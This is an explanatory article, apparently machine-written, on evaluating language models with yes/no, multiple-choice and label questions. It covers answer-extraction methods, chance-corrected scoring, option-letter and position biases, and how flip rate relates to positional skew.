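# Yes/no, multiple-choice and classification-label questions for language models: format biases and answer changes under rewording and reordering

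## Three ways to put the same case to a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character). It writes by picking one token after another. Researchers test these models largely with questions that allow only a fixed set of answers. Free writing is hard to grade because a correct answer can take any number of forms. When the model must choose yes or no, one of four letters, or one of the classes in a dataset, a few lines of code can compare its choice with the correct answer. Each question, together with its correct answer, is an item, and the list of correct answers is the answer key.

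The form of the question can change the answer, though. Some models lean towards a particular letter or towards "yes", and some change their answer when an experimenter reorders the options or rewords the question without altering its meaning. The easiest way to see where these influences enter is to keep one case fixed and change only how the question is asked.

### One patient, three questions

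In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned the rows of a public heart-disease dataset into short patient descriptions. One describes a man between 40 and 50 with non-anginal chest pain, which is pain that doesn't fit the pattern caused by reduced blood flow to the heart muscle. His blood pressure, cholesterol, fasting blood sugar and resting ECG are normal, and exercise does not cause angina. The record also includes a flat ST segment, which is part of the ECG trace.

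The label question below uses the study's own instruction. The other two are what a benchmark writer might make of the same man.

| Format | Question | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Label question | Predict whether this patient has heart disease. | heart disease; no heart disease |
| Constructed yes/no question | Does this patient have heart disease? | yes; no |
| Lettered choice | What is the most likely cause of this patient's chest pain? | A. acid reflux; B. heart disease; C. inflamed rib cartilage; D. a panic attack |

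For the label question, the writer invents very little. The two classes are the same for every patient, and the dataset recorded which one applies (a natural label) before anyone thought of testing a language model on it. Mayne and colleagues still had to sort numbers into bins, so that the prompt gives the same age range for a man of 41 and a man of 49, and write a sentence template to hold the values. But they made those choices once for the whole dataset, without considering any particular patient's answer.

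A yes/no question looks almost identical to a classification-label question, and with two classes the formats are hard to separate. Mayne and colleagues give an example from a dataset on employees in which GPT-5.2 answers "Yes" before naming the class. A yes/no question adds a claim for the model to affirm or deny, and the writer can word that claim either way. "Is this patient free of heart disease?" requests the same information as "Does this patient have heart disease?" but reverses the correct answer. When the question isn't based on a dataset column, the writer also decides how often the correct answer is "yes".

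The writer has to make up far more for the lettered choice. It needs three distractors (wrong options that look plausible), an order and a set of letters. B is the correct answer if the record is labelled "heart disease", but if the label is "no heart disease", the writer can't tell from the dataset whether the pain came from acid reflux, rib cartilage or panic. A doctor then has to judge the cause, or the patient has to be left out of the test.

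### Reading off the answer

Someone still has to establish what the model answered. The cheapest method skips the writing altogether. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the evaluator looks up the probability that the model gives to each option symbol as its next token. The most probable symbol counts as the answer:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(t \mid S)$$

where $S$ is the whole prompt. This is the first-token readout. It sounds mechanical, but it leaves room for choices. The letter after "Answer:" can be a token on its own or can share a token with the space before it, and Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, set out a reasonable case for each. According to a later summary of their results by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, treatment of that space can change accuracy by up to 11% and reorder a ranking of models.

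A second method scores the full text of each option. The model never writes "heart disease"; the evaluator feeds the phrase in and records how probable the model found each token of it. Multiplying those probabilities would penalise long options, since every extra token brings in another factor below one. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare exam questions, therefore takes the geometric mean over the $m$ tokens of option $A_i$:

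$$P(A_i) = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{m} q_j(a_j)\Big)^{1/m}$$

where $q_j(a_j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th token given the question and the tokens before it. The correction can decide the outcome. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.3 and another is three tokens with probability 0.6 each. The plain product favours the short option (0.3 against 0.216), while the geometric mean favours the long one (0.6 against 0.3). *PalmX 2025* (2025), a shared task on Arabic and Islamic culture, scores only the letters for this reason: option length then has no influence.

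Finally, the evaluator can let the model write a response and then extract the answer from the text. In *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a separate model extracts the chosen option and is instructed not to solve the question itself. It can also mark a response as having no clear answer or several conflicting answers. This method takes the most computation of those described here. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) compares the number of passes through the model: one to score a single given answer, one per option to score every option, and one per token to generate a response, which is usually many more.

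These methods often disagree, although they should give the same answer. The first-token readout made sense for older models. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret, so probabilities were the better guide. Developers later trained models to converse, and a conversational model may open with "Sure" or decline to answer. An evaluator who looks only at the first token misses the rest of the reply, including any refusal.

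In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the first-token readout with the option chosen in the written text for six models on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two disagreed on 51.4% of items, and accuracy was 41.0% by text and 34.9% by first token. For Mixtral 8x7b, they disagreed on 9.0% of items, and accuracy was almost the same. Llama2-7b-Chat also refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed that subject completely when scored by text, while the first-token readout still returned letters. Which result is right depends on whether the evaluator wants to know what the model could pick out or what a user would get.

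The first token of a model's reply can be a valid option letter without being the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is an article. The paper's remedy is to begin the model's reply with a phrase that leaves only the letter to fill in. This raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU from 33.9% to 72.1%. An instruction in the prompt raised it to 70.2%, so most of the gain probably came from reading the model's answers correctly rather than from better answers.

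Guo and colleagues found a more extreme failure in newer models. Their prompt quoted a lettered reading-comprehension item, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked the model to forecast how many out of 100 readers who had seen only a short note on the passage would get the item right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was an answer letter, so it was about to answer the quoted item first. The five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about $1.4 \times 10^{-15}$. The scoring procedure still returns a forecast because it rescales those five probabilities to add up to one.

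In another test on 240 passages, forecasts obtained this way from three Qwen3 models separated right from wrong readings no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the experimenters started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62. Guo and colleagues advise checking how much total probability the model gives the permitted options, and whether the most probable token is one of them, before using such a score.

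For many current models, evaluators have little choice but to parse the written answer. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that first-token probabilities do not measure the answer line at the end. Companies also withhold token probabilities, and *MORABLES* (2025) lists Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and o3-mini among the models that did not provide them to evaluators.

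Parsing can also introduce errors. A common type of rule, used in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, takes the first character of the response if it is a valid letter, which would again read "A possible answer could be C" as A. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried five extraction rules on open reasoning models. A strict rule that looks for phrases like "answer is X" ranked three Qwen3 models in the order 8B, 32B, 14B (sizes in billions of parameters), and a looser version of the rule reversed that order. Some responses gave the option's text where the rule expected a letter, and between 2.8% and 6.8% ran out of space before the reasoning ended. Jo and colleagues fed the reasoning back to the model with "Answer:" appended and read the answer from that. Qwen3-32B scored 87.1% with this method, against 82.1% under its best extraction rule, although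 the regenerated answer sometimes differs from one the model had already stated.

### What a score counts

Most benchmarks use fixed answers because grading them is objective and easy to automate. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) calls multiple choice the workhorse of the field for this reason, but argues that the practical advantage has shrunk. A model can now answer without seeing any options, and a second model can check the reply against a reference answer, agreeing with human graders about as well as they agree with each other.

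A good score is supposed to show that the model knows the subject or can reason about the case. In *What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?*, Shah, Gupta and Roth (2020) tested part of that expectation, that making a wrong option more obviously wrong should not lower the score. They replaced a wrong option with a copy of the question and changed its supporting text to match, and a leading model of the time fell from 85.2% to 7.9% on a set of science questions. Later language models work differently, so the size of that drop is weak evidence about them, but there is still reason to doubt what a correct answer proves. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) looked at items that models answered correctly under every order of the options, and found that the models could still treat other options as correct to some extent. A model that chooses "heart disease"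 over acid reflux, rib cartilage and panic has ranked it first among four options, but might not have named it unprompted.

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the answer key. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) describes the traditional practice as a single run and a ratio of hits. The chance level is the accuracy that random guessing would reach on average: 50% with two options and 25% with four. Raw accuracies from different formats are therefore not comparable. One way to put them on a common footing is a penalty of $1/(N-1)$ points for each wrong answer among $N$ options, a scheme that appears in *Check The Scoreboard* (2026). A random guesser then averages zero. If a model answers every item with accuracy $a$, its average score is

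$$a - \frac{1-a}{N-1} = \frac{a - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

so 75% on yes/no questions and 62.5% on four-option questions both come out at one half.

Chance level assumes that a guesser spreads its answers evenly. A model that always gives the same answer can score higher, depending on the base rate, which is the share of cases with a given label. If 600 of 1,000 heart records are labelled "no heart disease", a model that always gives that answer scores 60%. A model that gets 60% of the healthy patients and 60% of the sick ones right also scores 60%. Accuracy per class, computed separately for the cases under each label, distinguishes the two models. The first gets 100% of the healthy patients and 0% of the sick ones right, while the second gets 60% of each. The difference matters a great deal in medicine because the first model misses every sick patient.

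On the actual heart records, the 2025 models that Mayne and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 47.7% and 61.0%. If the two labels were equally common, the best score would be eleven points above what a model would get by always giving the same answer. That margin would shrink to one point if the same answer were correct for 60% of the records.

Converting a question from one format to another can unintentionally change the base rate of each answer. Shah and colleagues trained a model to judge each option of a lettered multiple-choice question separately, as correct or incorrect. Converted this way, the chest-pain question becomes four yes/no questions, one with the answer "yes" and three with the answer "no", so a model that always answers "no" scores 75%.

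### Why an answer changes

A model may answer "heart disease" today and "no heart disease" tomorrow purely by chance. Models usually draw each token at random from their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up. When Mayne and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B the same questions many times, the answers varied enough that someone who always predicted a model's most frequent answer to a question would sometimes have been wrong. Evaluators can remove most of this variation by always taking the most probable token.

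A superficial change alters a question's wording, layout or option order but not its information or correct answer. Moving "heart disease" from B to D is an example. If a model that chose B before the move now chooses D, only the letter has changed. If it now chooses acid reflux, the content of its answer has changed, which is called a flip. The number of flips an evaluator sees depends partly on how the answer is read. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues repeatedly reshuffled the options and computed the entropy of the answers, which is zero when the content never changes. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the entropy was 1.04 when answers were read from the first token and 0.68 when they were read from the written text.

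Other edits can legitimately change the answer. Mayne and colleagues give the example of two patients whose records differ only in age, where the model diagnoses heart disease in one but not the other. Age affects the risk of heart disease, so a good doctor might also answer differently, and it would be a mistake to count the change as instability. Replacing "non-anginal chest pain" with "chest pain not typical of angina" is a superficial edit, but shortening it to "chest pain" removes information. Adding "none of these" to the four lettered options doesn't change the patient's details, but it can change which option is correct.

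To tell whether an edit changed the answer or the answer varied at random, an experimenter also has to run the unedited prompt several times. If 5 answers in 100 change between runs of the same prompt, then 8 changes in 100 after a reordering are weak evidence that the order matters.

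## How the order and lettering of options change the answer

ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, put this item to Phi-3-mini, a small open model, in four versions. From one version to the next, every option moves down one place and the last one goes to the top, so each option appears once at each letter. In the original order "heat" is at A, and Phi-3-mini correctly answers A. It also answers A in the other three orders:

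| A | B | C | D | Probability of A | Probability of "heat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| electrical | heat | light | solar | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| solar | electrical | heat | light | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| light | solar | electrical | heat | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Phi-3-mini picks the same letter in all four orders, but that letter labels a different option each time, so the item flips. A benchmark that uses only the original order would count the item as correct, although Phi-3-mini's accuracy on it, averaged over the four orders, is 25%.

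In each row the two probabilities add up to one, so the remaining options get almost nothing. "Solar" gets almost nothing at D and 0.56 at A. Phi-3-mini does seem to have learned something about radiators, though its bias toward A is slightly stronger. "Heat" gets at least 0.32 wherever it is placed, and no other option in the table gets much probability except at A.

### Letter or place

Phi-3-mini's pull toward A may be a bias toward the symbol itself, whatever option it labels (an option-symbol prior), or a bias toward whichever option comes first. An ordinary lettered question can't distinguish the two because A always comes first.

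Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate the effects of order and lettering in 20 models. They first measured the combined effect by moving every correct answer in MMLU to the same lettered position. llama-30B scored 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. An instruction-trained version of falcon-40B scored 38.3% at A and 69.1% at D, and gpt-3.5-turbo did best at C. With every correct answer at A, llama-30B beat gpt-3.5-turbo (68.2% against 65.3%), although it was 14 points behind in the original order.

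To compare the two causes, they measured this unevenness with a single number. They grouped the items by the letter of the correct answer, computed the accuracy for each group, and took the standard deviation of those accuracies. It is zero if the letter makes no difference to accuracy. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points.

In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. A preference for the first place then no longer favoured a particular letter, but the unevenness fell only from 5.5 to 5.1. In another experiment, they removed the letters and had gpt-3.5-turbo write out the option it chose. The unevenness, now measured across places, fell to 1.0. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, it was 3.3 with ordinary letters, 3.7 with shuffled letters and 0.6 without letters. For this model, both experiments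 suggest that the letters were the main cause of the unevenness.

The evidence is less clear for the open models. Without letters, Zheng and colleagues had to score those models by the probability of each option's full text, so part of any change could come from the new scoring method. A position preference also remained in some of them, marginal in llama-13B but still pronounced in llama-30B and falcon-40B. In two Llama 2 models, the unevenness rose slightly on MMLU and ARC after the letters were removed, possibly because the letter and position preferences had been partly cancelling each other out.

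Nobody has a good explanation for why a model favours a particular letter. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among models of the same family, which share their training data. This counts against the idea that the bias arises because some letters are correct more often in the training text. Worked examples in the prompt could also change which letter a model favoured. Without examples, llama-30B avoided C, but with five it leaned towards C. Among later models, *SCOPE* (2025) reports that the ChatGPT and LLaMA models it tested chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last.

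In some newer models, an option's position may matter more than its letter. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, and six of their seven open models leaned towards the first one listed. Replacing the labels A and B with randomly selected tokens made no meaningful difference to the results. If the models had been drawn to the letter A itself, the lean should have weakened. Buchanan and Foster mention this check only in a footnote and give no figures, so it is weak evidence.

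In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied how a model gets from the content of an option to its letter. They copied internal activations from one run of a model into another and checked whether the predicted letter changed. They traced the choice of letter to attention, which moves information between tokens, in a few middle layers. Later layers then raised the probability of the chosen letter, an increase they associated with a small set of attention heads. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a method that reduces the letter preference by pruning parameters and adding an extra option to the list. Neither study explains why one model favours A and another D.

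### When the preference decides the answer

A model with a letter preference still answers many items by their content. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found performance losses of 13% to 75% from reordering options in the models of 2023. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that a model is most likely to change its answer when it is uncertain between its leading options, because a modest preference for a position is then enough to decide the answer.

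Ok and colleagues tested this on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. They measured how well the gap in probability between the two most likely answer letters in the original order predicted which items would flip. In the typical case, a randomly chosen item that flips has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable item 85% of the time. Accuracy could explain part of this result, since an item that a model gets right in every order can't flip. But the figure was still 76% among items that a model got wrong in every order, where a flip means switching from one wrong option to another.

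Ok and colleagues estimated each model's preference for particular option letters (its option-symbol prior) on 5% of the items, and found that the answers that changed on the remaining items leaned towards the same letters. So the closeness of the options is associated with whether an answer changes, and the letter preference with which letter it changes to. Ok and colleagues note that these are associations, and that they haven't shown uncertainty inside the model to be the cause.

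Buchanan and Foster came nearer to a causal test by controlling how evenly matched the options were. The options were portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. They showed every pair in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different portfolio. Across seven open models, this never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where the higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs where the two portfolios were about equally attractive according to the model's estimated preferences. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the seven, had the highest rate on these near-ties, at 59%.

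Buchanan and Foster also offered models a choice between two copies of the same portfolio. For such a pair, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, tested without extended reasoning, chose one label nearly every time, whereas a chooser with no preference for label or position would split its answers evenly. They point out that this does no harm here, since both labels lead to the same portfolio. It becomes a problem when the options are close but different.

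### Models of 2025 and 2026

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of moving every correct MMLU answer to one letter, with models up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letter, in percentage points. "Reasoning" means the model was prompted to think step by step before answering (chain of thought).

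| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Reasoning narrows the gap for every model here except GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are less affected, but in their results the gap shrinks mainly between the smallest model and the larger ones. Averaged over the four columns, the gap is 3.8 points for Qwen3-32B, 6.6 for the much larger Qwen3-235B and 4.4 for GPT-5.2.

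The 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B show how much harm worked examples can do. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed, which could teach the model a letter preference it didn't have before. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) found a similar problem in a medical language model, which answered A on 76% of questions when the prompt included examples, although A was correct on 32.2%. Only 23.4% of questions got a consistent answer across the five ordering conditions.

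A model with a small gap in English can have a large one in another language. With reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. The other languages had far fewer questions (25 per subject), so their figures are noisier, but sampling error is unlikely to explain differences this large. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in all five languages.

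Li and colleagues describe reasoning models, which they call thinking models, as nearly immune to position bias. Their multiple-choice evidence for this comes from two models. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap shrank when thinking was on, and DeepSeek-V4's was already so small with ordinary reasoning that thinking could do little to reduce it.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight more reasoning models on 1,037 five-option questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each model answered the questions with the options in their original order and again with the options shuffled. Results for four of the eight models are shown below.

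| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, shuffled | Right only in original order | Right only when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 items | 2 items |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 items | 6 items |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 items | 32 items |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 items | 158 items |

A stable accuracy score can hide many changed answers. In the last row, the 7B model's score moved by less than one point, but 308 items (30%) went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This undercounts the changed answers because neither column includes changes from one wrong option to another.

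Ku takes the near-equal numbers of gains and losses as a sign that the small models answer partly at random and that order isn't responsible, but the balance alone doesn't show that. A model with a strong preference for A would gain the items whose correct answer moved to A and lose those whose correct answer moved away from it, and a random shuffle produces about as many of one as of the other. Two other results support Ku's reading better. The letters the models chose didn't differ significantly from an even spread. And when Ku asked each question five times unchanged, the 7B model gave the same answer every time on only 35.3% of items, compared with 92.8% for GPT-5. Random variation alone could therefore produce changes on this scale in the 7B model.

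GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 also lost 3.4 and 2.5 points of accuracy, respectively, when Ku turned their thinking off. But Ku didn't repeat the shuffling test with thinking off, so we can't tell whether thinking made them stable or the questions were easy for them.

Newer models also change some answers when a question is repeated with its options in the same order, so the effect of reordering has to be measured against repetition. Ok and colleagues put 535 MMLU items to three closed models, asked for a one-letter reply, and compared how often the answer changed between two calls with the same order and between two calls with different orders. gpt-6.1-sol changed its answer on 1.7% of items with the same order and 1.6% with different orders. For gpt-5.6-terra, the rates were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only gpt-6-luna showed a clear effect of order, with its rate rising from 16.8% to 21.0%. Its answer changed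 at least once across all four orders on 34.2% of items, but part of that is random variation.

Reasoning before answering can also strengthen a model's bias towards one position. Buchanan and Foster had four models of 8 to 9 billion parameters choose a portfolio, either directly or after explaining their reasoning, and estimated how strongly each leaned towards the first option. Converted into probabilities, the estimates give Llama 3.1 8B a 54% chance of picking the first of two equally good portfolios when it answers directly and a 93% chance after reasoning. The chance rose from 67% to 89% for Gemma 2 9B and from 59% to 82% for Ministral 3 8B. For Qwen3-8B it fell from 58% to 24%, turning a mild preference for the first option into a clear preference for the second.

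Reasoning made all four models respond more strongly to expected return, but the lean toward the first-listed option grew faster. On the fitted estimates, being listed first affected Llama 3.1 8B's choices about as much as an extra 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning, and about as much as an extra 14 points with it. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may introduce its own path dependence, or rationalise a choice that the position had already favoured.

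Order can also affect what a capable model notices. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a piece of machine-learning research with a copy that contained a planted flaw, and they often picked the original in one order but not in the other. A second model checked the explanations from the successful order and found that Opus 4.6 had caught the planted flaw in 92.0% of these cases, even though it chose the flawed version in the other order. If Opus 4.6 had simply been favouring the first version, its explanations should often have missed the flaw.

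### Why the results disagree

Qwen3-8B was tested in both the study where reasoning helped and the one where it hurt. On MMLU, reasoning narrowed the model's gap from 6.6 to 5.0 points, while on portfolios it made the model's bias stronger and reversed its direction. Since both studies used the same model, the difference must come from the task or the measurement, not model size.

Reasoning can help with an MMLU question because the question has a correct answer, and working through it can turn up a fact that separates the options. A choice between more return and less risk depends on taste, so reasoning may produce arguments for both portfolios without settling the matter, and the order of the options can then affect the choice. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the finding that position did not affect the choice when one portfolio was plainly better.

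The studies also measure different things. Li and colleagues report how much accuracy changes with the letter of the correct answer, and Ku counts items that change between right and wrong. Buchanan and Foster estimate a bias that can exist without changing any choices, as it did on their easy pairs. A model could therefore do well on the first two measures and badly on the third.

Question difficulty probably explains much of the rest. In *Bits or permutations?*, Tamba ran four commercial models through every order of the options and could detect position bias only where base accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models make too few errors for order to have a detectable effect. GPT-5 scored 98.8% on the LSAT, which is above the range, so Ku's result is weak evidence of how the model would behave on questions that are hard for it. The same caution applies to results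 for any frontier model on MMLU.

"Reasoning" can refer to a prompt instruction or to training. Zheng and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the unevenness on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 4.5. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, were trained extensively to reason before they answer. But long reasoning doesn't guarantee stable answers either. The 7B model in Ku's table was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and still switched between right and wrong answers on 30% of items.

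### Questions with no answer key

If a model tends to choose A on an exam, its accuracy rises on items where A is correct and falls on the others, so an evaluator with an answer key can detect the tendency. Researchers also give models opinion surveys and value questions, where no option is correct and it is hard to tell a preference for the letter A from an opinion.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions that each offer a traditional and a secular course of action, with the traditional one always at A. On 70 questions it chooses based on content, and its answers split evenly, 35 to 35. On the other 30, the content doesn't tip it toward either option, and it picks A. It therefore gives 65 traditional answers and 35 secular ones, and a researcher might report a traditional leaning that the model doesn't have. If the secular option had always been at A, the same model would have given 65 secular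 answers and appeared to lean secular.

Comparing models doesn't remove the problem, because each model can favour a different slot. Didenko and colleagues note that a fixed order adds a constant offset to each model's score, and that the size and direction of the offset depend on the model. They cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67% of the time.

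Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) examined the survey answers of 43 language models and, according to Didenko and colleagues, found a preference for the option labelled A that persisted when the options appeared in random order. After they adjusted for order and label, the answers moved towards what a respondent choosing at random would give, so much of what had looked like opinion was an effect of the format. Randomising the order stops a preference for A from always favouring the same opinion, but an even split after randomisation may come either from a model with balanced views or from one that ignores the content and picks A.

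Order can have only a small effect even in tests without an answer key. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten options representing different cultural regions, and rotated the options so that each region appeared about equally often in every position. The association between position and choice was negligible by the usual standard (a Cramér's V of 0.05 to 0.09, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Models still slightly preferred the first option. When they chose the Confucian Asian option, it was listed first 15.6% of the time, against an expected 10%. These figures pool all 17 models, so one model's preference for early options could partly cancel out another's preference for late ones.

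## Measuring and correcting option-order effects

An evaluator can measure how strongly option order affects a model by asking each question several times with the options in different orders. This does not require knowing the correct answers, so it works for opinion surveys as well as exams. A poorly balanced set of orders can create an apparent letter preference or hide a real one.

### Asking each item in every rotation

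Ok and colleagues use cyclic reordering, the scheme behind the four versions of the radiator question, in which each rotation moves every option down one letter. If there are $K$ options and the letters are numbered from 0, the option that starts at letter $j$ is at letter

$$\pi_s(j) = (j+s) \bmod K$$

in rotation $s$, where $s$ runs from 0 to $K-1$. Over the $K$ rotations, each option appears at each letter exactly once.

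The evaluator then translates each letter back into the option it stood for. If the model chose the same option every time, the item is stable; otherwise it flips. The flip rate $FL$ is the share of items that flip.

Accuracy limits how high the flip rate can be. With $N$ items there are $NK$ answers, and $NK(1-A)$ of them are wrong, where $A$ is the accuracy averaged over all rotations. On a flipping item the model chooses at least two different options. Only one option is correct, so every flipping item accounts for at least one wrong answer. The number of flipping items therefore can't exceed the number of wrong answers, which gives

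$$FL \le \min(1,\; K(1-A))$$

A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. At 75% accuracy or below, the bound is 100% and no longer limits the flip rate. A low flip rate on an easy benchmark may therefore show only that the benchmark is easy.

Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy across their combinations of model and benchmark. On four-option benchmarks where accuracy was above 75%, the bound alone would produce a correlation about as strong as the one they observed. Where accuracy was lower and the bound had no effect, the correlation was still −0.88, so accurate models must also flip less for some other reason.

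Testing only four rotations of the answer options misses some flips. Ok and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks, using all 24 option orders. On average, 37.7% of items flipped under the rotations and 47.2% under the full set. About one in ten items that were stable under the rotations flipped under another balanced set of four orders. The combinations of model and benchmark with the most flips were nearly the same either way, so rotations are good enough for comparing models, but they don't guarantee that a particular answer is stable.

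### Flip rate times skew

A simple way to look for a letter preference is to count how often the model chose each letter and take the standard deviation of the shares. With four options, the standard deviation is zero if every letter gets 25% of the answers. On a benchmark run in its original order, this number would also reflect where the benchmark's writers put the correct answers, a problem that rotating the options removes.

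Ok and colleagues prove that under rotation this standard deviation is the product of two quantities. On a stable item, the model follows the same option through every letter, so the item adds one answer to each letter and can't make the shares uneven. Any unevenness has to come from the flipping items. Let $g(r)$ be the share of the flipping items' answers that fall on letter $r$. The share of all answers on that letter is then

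$$f(r) = (1-FL)\,\frac{1}{K} + FL\cdot g(r)$$

Subtracting $1/K$ from both sides gives $f(r) - 1/K = FL\,(g(r) - 1/K)$. Every deviation from an even share is therefore $FL$ times the corresponding deviation among the flipping items, and the same holds for the standard deviations:

$$\mathrm{std}(f) = FL \cdot \mathrm{std}(g)$$

The last term, $\mathrm{std}(g)$, is the positional skew. It measures how unevenly the answers to flipping items fall on the letters.

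Two invented models show why it helps to separate the two quantities:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% | 10% |
| Flipping items' answers on A | 55% | 85% |
| Flipping items' answers on each other letter | 15% | 5% |
| Positional skew | 0.173 | 0.346 |
| All answers on A | 31% | 31% |
| Standard deviation of letter shares | 0.035 | 0.035 |

For Model X, the stable items contribute $0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.20$ to the share of A and the flipping items contribute $0.20 \times 0.55 = 0.11$. For Model Y, the contributions are 0.225 and 0.085. Both models choose A 31% of the time, so they get the same score on any measure based on letter shares. But reordering changes Model X's answer on twice as many items as Model Y's. Model Y is therefore better for someone who relies on individual answers, though the difference doesn't matter for someone who only needs totals over many rotated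 questions.

This also happens with real models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA (a two-option test of physical common sense) and Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA (a four-option test of logical reasoning) have nearly the same standard deviation but opposite combinations of flip rate and skew. Ok and colleagues also compared base models with the versions that developers had trained further for release. In about one in six of the comparisons where both changes were larger than sampling noise, the standard deviation and the flip rate moved in opposite directions. The released versions usually flipped less, but their remaining flips could favour particular letters more heavily.

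The identity is arithmetic and doesn't explain why a model flips or leans. It also requires every option to appear equally often at every letter. When Ok and colleagues instead drew four random orders for each item, the standard deviation typically differed from the product by about 16%, and by as much as 67%. An evaluator who has already used random orders can correct the result by subtracting the unevenness that the stable items contribute, which doesn't require an answer key either.

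### Measuring with an answer key

The unevenness score that Zheng and colleagues used to compare the effects of letters and positions is called RStd, short for the standard deviation of recalls. If $A_j$ is the accuracy on items whose correct answer is at letter $j$, and $\bar{A}$ is the mean of these accuracies, then

$$\mathrm{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}(A_j-\bar{A})^2}$$

When each question is asked in only one order, each $A_j$ is computed from different items. If the questions with the answer at D happen to be harder, the model could appear biased against D. With rotation, every item contributes to every $A_j$. Stable items again have no effect on the differences, because the model gets them right at every letter or wrong at every letter. RStd is therefore also the flip rate multiplied by $\mathrm{std}(h)$, where $h_j$ is the accuracy on flipping items when the correct option is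 at letter $j$.

That second quantity can differ from the positional skew. Suppose a model answers A, C, C and A in the four rotations of an item. Those letters mean it alternated between the option that started at A and the one that started at B. If the option that started at A is correct, the model gets the item right when that option is at A or C and wrong when it is at B or D. If the option that started at C is correct, the model is wrong every time. The model chose the same letters in both cases, but its accuracy depends on the position of the correct answer only in the first. In practice the two quantities are strongly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across models and benchmarks.

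### Dividing out the letter preference

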